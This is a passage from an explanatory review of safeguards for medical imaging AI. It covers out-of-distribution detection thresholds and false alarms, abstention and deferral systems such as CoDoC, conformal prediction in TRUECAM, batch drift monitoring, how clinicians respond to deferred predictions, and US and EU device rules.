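The detector catches 75 of the 100 OOD images, but only 13% of its flags are correct. That share depends on how common OOD images are. With the same detector and threshold, about 1.5% of flags would be correct if 10 in 10,000 images were OOD, and 62.5% if 1,000 were.

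A detector can be worth using even if most of its flags are wrong. Here, staff review 6.6 good images for each OOD image caught, which is worthwhile if one wrong answer on an OOD image does more harm than 6.6 needless reviews. A study of tuberculosis screening in China, *AI-Powered Chest X-Ray for Diagnosing Pulmonary Tuberculosis*, shows the same trade-off with software that looks for the disease itself. The software flagged 13,515 of 93,319 people. Only 229 of those flagged (1.7%) had confirmed tuberculosis, but radiologists had found just 70 of the 229.

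The number of good images used to set the threshold also matters. With only 100, a threshold meant to reject 5% of good images may reject between about 2% and 11%. With 1,000, the range narrows to roughly 4% to 6.5%.

A developer who has examples of failures can instead choose the threshold that maximises Youden's J, the share of failures caught minus the share of good cases flagged, as Bennett and colleagues did for their liver model. This implicitly weights a missed failure against a false alarm by the ratio of good cases to failures in the data. Their validation set had 348 acceptable outlines and 52 failures, so one missed failure counted as much as about seven false alarms. If they had used their internal test set, which had 13 failures, it would have counted as much as 30 false alarms.

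### Gates in series

False alarms add up when an image has to pass several checks. If three independent gates each accept 95% of good images, 85.7% (0.95³) pass all three. Together the gates reject the other 14.3%, or 1,412 of the 9,900 good images in the example. The total would be 5% if all three gates rejected the same images, and 15% if no two gates rejected the same image.

To keep the total at 5%, each of three independent gates could reject only 1.7% of good images, and each would then miss more bad ones. It makes sense to give most of the 5% to the checks that need it. A body-part check can reject nearly all knee X-rays with hardly any false alarms, so it needs little, while an open-ended detector needs more. The hospital should measure the total on its own images, because the rejected patients may be mostly from one group, as with older people in retinal screening.

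### Why thresholds drift

A threshold depends on the scores of the images used to set it. Suppose the scores of good images follow a bell curve, and the threshold rejects the highest 5%. If a second hospital's scanner raises every score by half a standard deviation, the same threshold rejects 13% of good images there. If the scanner raises scores by a full standard deviation, the rejection rate is 26%.

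Similarly, in the liver study, the softmax confidence threshold flagged 20% of acceptable outlines in the internal test and 48% in the external one, and the best method's false alarm rate nearly doubled. False alarms in brain MRI also varied widely between scanners.

A model update can have the same effect without any change in the images. Retraining changes the network's features and logits, so a distance of 30, for example, may be unusual in the old version and ordinary in the new one.

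Correcting the false alarm rate is fairly easy because it takes only recent good images from the site. The hospital runs them through the current model and sets a new threshold that accepts 95% of them. Someone should look at a sample of the images first, because if a faulty scanner has spoiled a third of them, the new threshold will accept most of the spoiled ones.

Measuring how many failures the new threshold misses is much harder. In the example, a hospital could review all 570 flagged images and a random 500 of the 9,430 accepted ones. It would expect to find only one or two of the 25 missed OOD images in that sample. If it found none, the true number of missed images could still be as high as about 57.

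Bennett and colleagues call for research on this problem but don't offer a solution. One partial remedy is to keep every failure that staff find and run them all through each new version of the model. This would show whether the detector still catches the old failures, but an updated model may fail on different images.

### Withholding the whole answer

The simplest form of abstention is to withhold everything the model would have reported about an image. *An interpretable machine learning system for colorectal cancer diagnosis from pathology slides* gives the accuracy on the remaining slides when the least confident ones go to a pathologist:

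| Slides withheld | Accuracy on the rest |
|---|---|
| None | about 93.5% |
| 4% | about 95% |
| 16% | 97.3% |
| 50% | 99.5% |

These figures imply that the model was wrong on about a quarter of the first 16% of slides withheld, but on only about 6% of the next 34%, which is roughly its error rate across all slides. Raising the withheld share from 16% to 50% therefore catches about as many errors per additional slide as withholding slides at random from the full set would.

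Abstention also can't compensate for a model that has become unreliable. In *Uncertainty-Aware Prediction Across Endoscopic Domains*, a model's AUROC for reading digestive tract images fell from 0.994 on familiar data to 0.723 on images acquired differently. With the best of three uncertainty scores, the area under the accuracy–coverage curve (like AURC, but higher is better) fell from 0.996 on familiar data to 0.786 after a change in resolution.

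### Withholding one finding

A chest X-ray model can also abstain on individual findings, for example by reporting effusion but leaving consolidation to the radiologist. *AI Refuses Unclear Chest X-Rays to Cut Errors* (Yesil, 2026) reports that this kind of abstention raised balanced accuracy by 0.07 to 0.09 for four findings. The article summarises a paper in *Scientific Reports*. *Multi-pathology Chest X-ray Classification with Rejection Mechanisms* (Aperstein, Tzahar and colleagues, 2025) appears to be an earlier version of that paper, and uses the same type of network, abstention rule and three test collections.

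The rule uses the entropy of the model's yes-or-no probability for each finding. Entropy is highest, at 0.693, when the probability is 0.5. The system treats a finding as uncertain if its entropy exceeds a threshold. Aperstein and colleagues set this threshold from the entropies of correctly classified training images. With a threshold of 0.69, a finding is uncertain only if its probability is between about 0.46 and 0.54, while a threshold of 0.58 widens that range to about 0.27 to 0.73. In the 2025 version, the system rejected a film only if all four findings were uncertain.

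The 2025 results are much weaker than the headline result reported later. On the NIH chest films, the system withheld 25% to 46% of answers for each finding, yet the AUROC fell for three of the four findings. For consolidation, it fell from 0.733 to 0.680. Aperstein and colleagues attribute the drop to domain shift. Another possible reason is that, for a rare finding, a probability near 0.5 may be among the highest the model gives. Withholding those cases would then remove many of the patients the model had ranked correctly and leave the ones it had confidently missed.

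They also report that entropy-based abstention raised the average AUROC from 0.79 to 0.83 in a combined comparison. But the four figures in their table average 0.80, so the improvement is very small.

The revised work instead measures balanced accuracy at a fixed operating point. ApartsinProjects' *Selective Multipathology Chest X-Ray Classification via Rejection Mechanisms (R3)* (2026), a summary of the manuscript as of June, reports gains of 0.04 to 0.09 on 11,212 NIH films when the model answers 70% of the time. The intervals exclude zero, and the benefit also appeared when the researchers left one collection out of training. This is better evidence that abstention helps, but it doesn't overturn the earlier result because balanced accuracy and AUROC measure different things.

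Withholding 30% of the answers for each finding may save less work than it seems. If the withheld answers were independent across the four findings, 76% of films would have at least one answer withheld (1 − 0.7⁴), and a radiologist would have to open all of those films. The method also offers little protection against foreign images, because a knee X-ray can get four confident "no" answers.

### Learning when to defer

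All these rules depend only on the model's uncertainty. But deferring a difficult case helps only if the clinician is more likely than the model to get it right. CoDoC, a system from Google and DeepMind, uses past cases to learn when this is true. *Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis* (Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues, 2022), a preprint of a paper that *Nature Medicine* published in 2023, describes the system.

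CoDoC needs a set of past cases, each with the model's confidence score, the clinician's opinion and the true diagnosis. It doesn't change the diagnostic model or process the image. From the past cases, it estimates how often the model and the clinician are each right at every score, smoothing the estimates because positive cases are scarce. It then defers to the clinician at scores where the clinician does better. For example, if clinicians are right in 85% of cases with a score near 0.4 and the model in 70%, CoDoC defers those cases. A setting determines how much a missed cancer counts relative to a false alarm.

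A small set of cases usually leaves many thresholds that look equally good. Smoothing the curves makes them cross at definite points, which gives one answer.

Dvijotham and colleagues tested CoDoC on mammograms from 25,856 women in the UK, 414 of whom had cancer. Two readers normally assess each UK mammogram, with a third opinion if needed. These are two versions of CoDoC that defer to this full process, one set for more detections and the other for fewer false alarms:

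| | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Double reading | 67.6% | 96.1% |
| CoDoC, more detections | 71.0% | 95.1% |
| CoDoC, fewer false alarms | 68.3% | 96.9% |

The system also cut the number of human readings by 66%. On a second US dataset, CoDoC raised specificity from the radiologists' 84.5% to 90.9% at the same sensitivity of 96.7%, but that sensitivity is based on only about 30 cancers.

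For tuberculosis, CoDoC reduced false positives by 5–15% with three of five commercial products. With the other two, no rule based on their confidence scores could have improved results significantly. A deferral system can't learn when to defer if the model's score doesn't indicate where clinicians do better. For the same reason, CoDoC can't defer a film showing an unfamiliar disease if it gets the same confident score as an ordinary healthy film.

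### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction gives a set of possible answers instead of one, with a stated error rate. TRUECAM, the lung cancer system by Zhang and colleagues, uses it to tell two types of tumour apart, adenocarcinoma and squamous cell carcinoma:

1. Choose an error rate α, such as 5%.
2. Take patients with known diagnoses who were not in the training set. For each one, compute s = 1 − p, where p is the model's probability for the true diagnosis.
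3. Sort the values of s from lowest to highest. With R patients, the threshold q is the value at position (R + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. For 100 patients and α = 5%, it is the 96th.
4. For a new patient, include every diagnosis whose probability is at least 1 − q.

If q is 0.7, a diagnosis needs a probability of at least 0.3 to be included. Probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 for the two tumour types give a single answer, while 0.6 and 0.4 give both, which amounts to abstaining.

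The set will contain the true diagnosis at least 95% of the time if new patients come from the same distribution as the calibration patients. This is because the new patient's s is equally likely to have any rank among the 101 values, so it has at least a 95% chance of being no higher than the 96th.

This guarantee is an average over all patients, so the error rate among those who get a single answer can be higher. If the sets for 20 of 100 patients contain both tumour types, those 20 sets can't be wrong, and all five permitted errors could be among the other 80 patients, an error rate of 6.25%.

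At α = 5%, one TRUECAM model abstained on about 15 of 89 test patients and cut the number misclassified from 14 to fewer than four. Stricter guarantees require many more abstentions. At α = 1%, a simpler version of the system lowered the error rate among definite answers from about one in eight to one in 50, but the published counts imply that it gave a definite answer for fewer than half of the patients.

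### When the guarantee lapses

Zhang and colleagues also gave TRUECAM 218 slides of normal lung tissue, for which neither tumour type is correct. When normal slides made up half of the input and were not screened out, the prediction sets contained the correct label only 47.7% of the time. This is close to the expected 47.5%, the average of 95% coverage on cancer slides and zero on normal ones. The calibration still worked for cancer slides, but the 95% coverage guarantee did not hold for the full mix of slides.

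A milder shift can break the guarantee too. If a new stain lowers the model's probabilities for the true diagnosis, more patients will have an s above the old q. Recalibrating on local patients restores the guarantee, and ordinary diagnosed cases are enough for this kind of shift. Zhang and colleagues recalibrated on 100 patients from a second collection, and coverage on the rest of that collection met the target.

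Normal slides need an OOD detector. TRUECAM's network includes a change that is meant to keep visually different images from getting similar features. With its smaller network, the best OOD score had an AUROC of 0.960. To catch 98% of the normal slides, the detector had to reject 13.1% of the valid ones. Coverage then rose to 93.1%.

The best score was based on the average softmax confidence of the slide's tiles. The network's uncertainty estimate reached an AUROC of 0.910. With two large pathology models, the uncertainty estimate did better than the softmax score, with AUROCs of 0.983 and 0.993. Zhang and colleagues picked the better score for each model using the same normal slides, so these figures are probably a little optimistic.

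A further step, conformal risk control, enlarges the answer sets to allow for OOD slides that slip through. Coverage stayed close to 95% as the share of normal slides grew, though with more abstentions. But a hospital would have to know roughly what slips through, and the tests used only one kind of OOD slide.

### Monitoring batches

Some shifts are too slight to detect in a single image but can be detected in the average of many. Suppose a new scanner setting raises every OOD score by 0.2 standard deviations. On single images, the detector is hardly better than chance, with an AUROC of 0.56. But the average score of 400 images normally varies by 0.05 standard deviations, so the shift moves the average by four times its usual variation.

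Kore, Abbasi Bavil and colleagues (2024), in *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data*, tried this on 239,235 chest X-rays from a Canadian hospital group. They used an autoencoder's features and a diagnostic model's outputs to test whether two batches of X-rays could come from the same distribution. The method detected the arrival of Covid-19 in 2020, though with a delay. The diagnostic model's average AUROC barely changed, so a hospital that tracked only AUROC would have missed the shift.

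Kore and colleagues also changed the mix of patients artificially, in batches of 4,000. A 5% increase in patients aged 18 to 35 was enough for detection, while patients over 65 had to increase by 30%. They couldn't explain the difference. When they changed the share of men, batches of 500 never gave a significant result, and batches of 4,000 gave one only at a 40% increase.

A department that takes 1,000 chest films a day collects 4,000 in four days, but one that takes 50 a day needs almost three months. Testing more often on overlapping batches would shorten the wait but cause more false alarms. When nothing has changed, one test in 20 still raises an alarm at the usual significance level of 5%. Kore and colleagues did not correct for repeated testing.

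A simpler measure is the share of images that the detector flags. With a threshold that normally flags 5%, a batch of 500 should have about 25 flags, and more than 40 would be very unusual. If a new scanner doubled the rate to 10%, one such batch would probably reveal it.

Batch monitoring is poor at finding a few bad images among many good ones. If 1% of images score three standard deviations too high, the average moves by only 0.03 standard deviations, and it takes about 10,000 images to detect that shift clearly. A batch alarm also doesn't prove that the model's performance has dropped, as the stable AUROC during the pandemic shows. Kore and colleagues recommend treating an alarm as a signal to label new images and retest the model, which takes less work than doing so continuously.

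### How clinicians respond

Simulations of abstention, including the CoDoC tests, assume that clinicians handle a deferred case as they would without AI. In *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025), Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues tested this assumption with 259 clinicians from nine US states. Each clinician decided how to treat nine hospital patients with acute respiratory failure, who were based on real cases. The possible causes were pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, in any combination.

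The first three cases came without AI. For the other six, one group saw all the AI's predictions. For the other group, a message that the model "defers to you" replaced every wrong prediction and a few correct ones.

For conditions that the AI tended to get wrong, treatment decisions were 62% accurate without AI and 50% accurate when clinicians saw its wrong predictions. A missed flag can lead to this kind of drop because the clinician gets a wrong answer with no warning.

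Withholding the wrong predictions restored part of the lost accuracy, but clinicians left significantly more conditions untreated than they did without AI. The effect was strongest among those who had never used AI in their practice. Some may have taken a withheld prediction as a sign that the disease was absent, even though they had all confirmed beforehand that it was not. Jabbour and colleagues point out that undertreatment may be the more dangerous error in these patients.

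The study used written cases, and the cases without AI always came first, so practice or fatigue could have affected the results. It also didn't test warnings about the image itself, such as "the image is too blurred to read", which might be harder to mistake for a negative result than "the model defers to you". Still, CoDoC's simulated gains may be too high, since they rely on opinions that clinicians gave without knowing that a model had deferred to them.

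### What device rules require

US and EU rules require manufacturers to state which inputs their software is meant for, but they don't prescribe a particular OOD detector. Under the US regulation for radiology triage software, 21 CFR 892.2080, labelling must cover the intended patients, compatible scanners, input image requirements and situations in which the software may fail. The regulation for retinal diagnostic software, 21 CFR 886.1100, also requires training in how to take good photographs and a warning against screening for other diseases.

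The EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, requires instructions for high-risk systems to describe known circumstances that can reduce accuracy and, where appropriate, to specify the input data. Organisations that use such a system must ensure that any input data they control are relevant to its purpose. These duties don't apply yet.

The EU's Medical Device Regulation of 2017 requires manufacturers to reduce risks first through safe design, then through protective measures such as alarms, and only then through warnings to the user. Sending a knee X-ray to a chest model is a foreseeable mistake, so under this order an automatic check is preferable to a warning in the manual.
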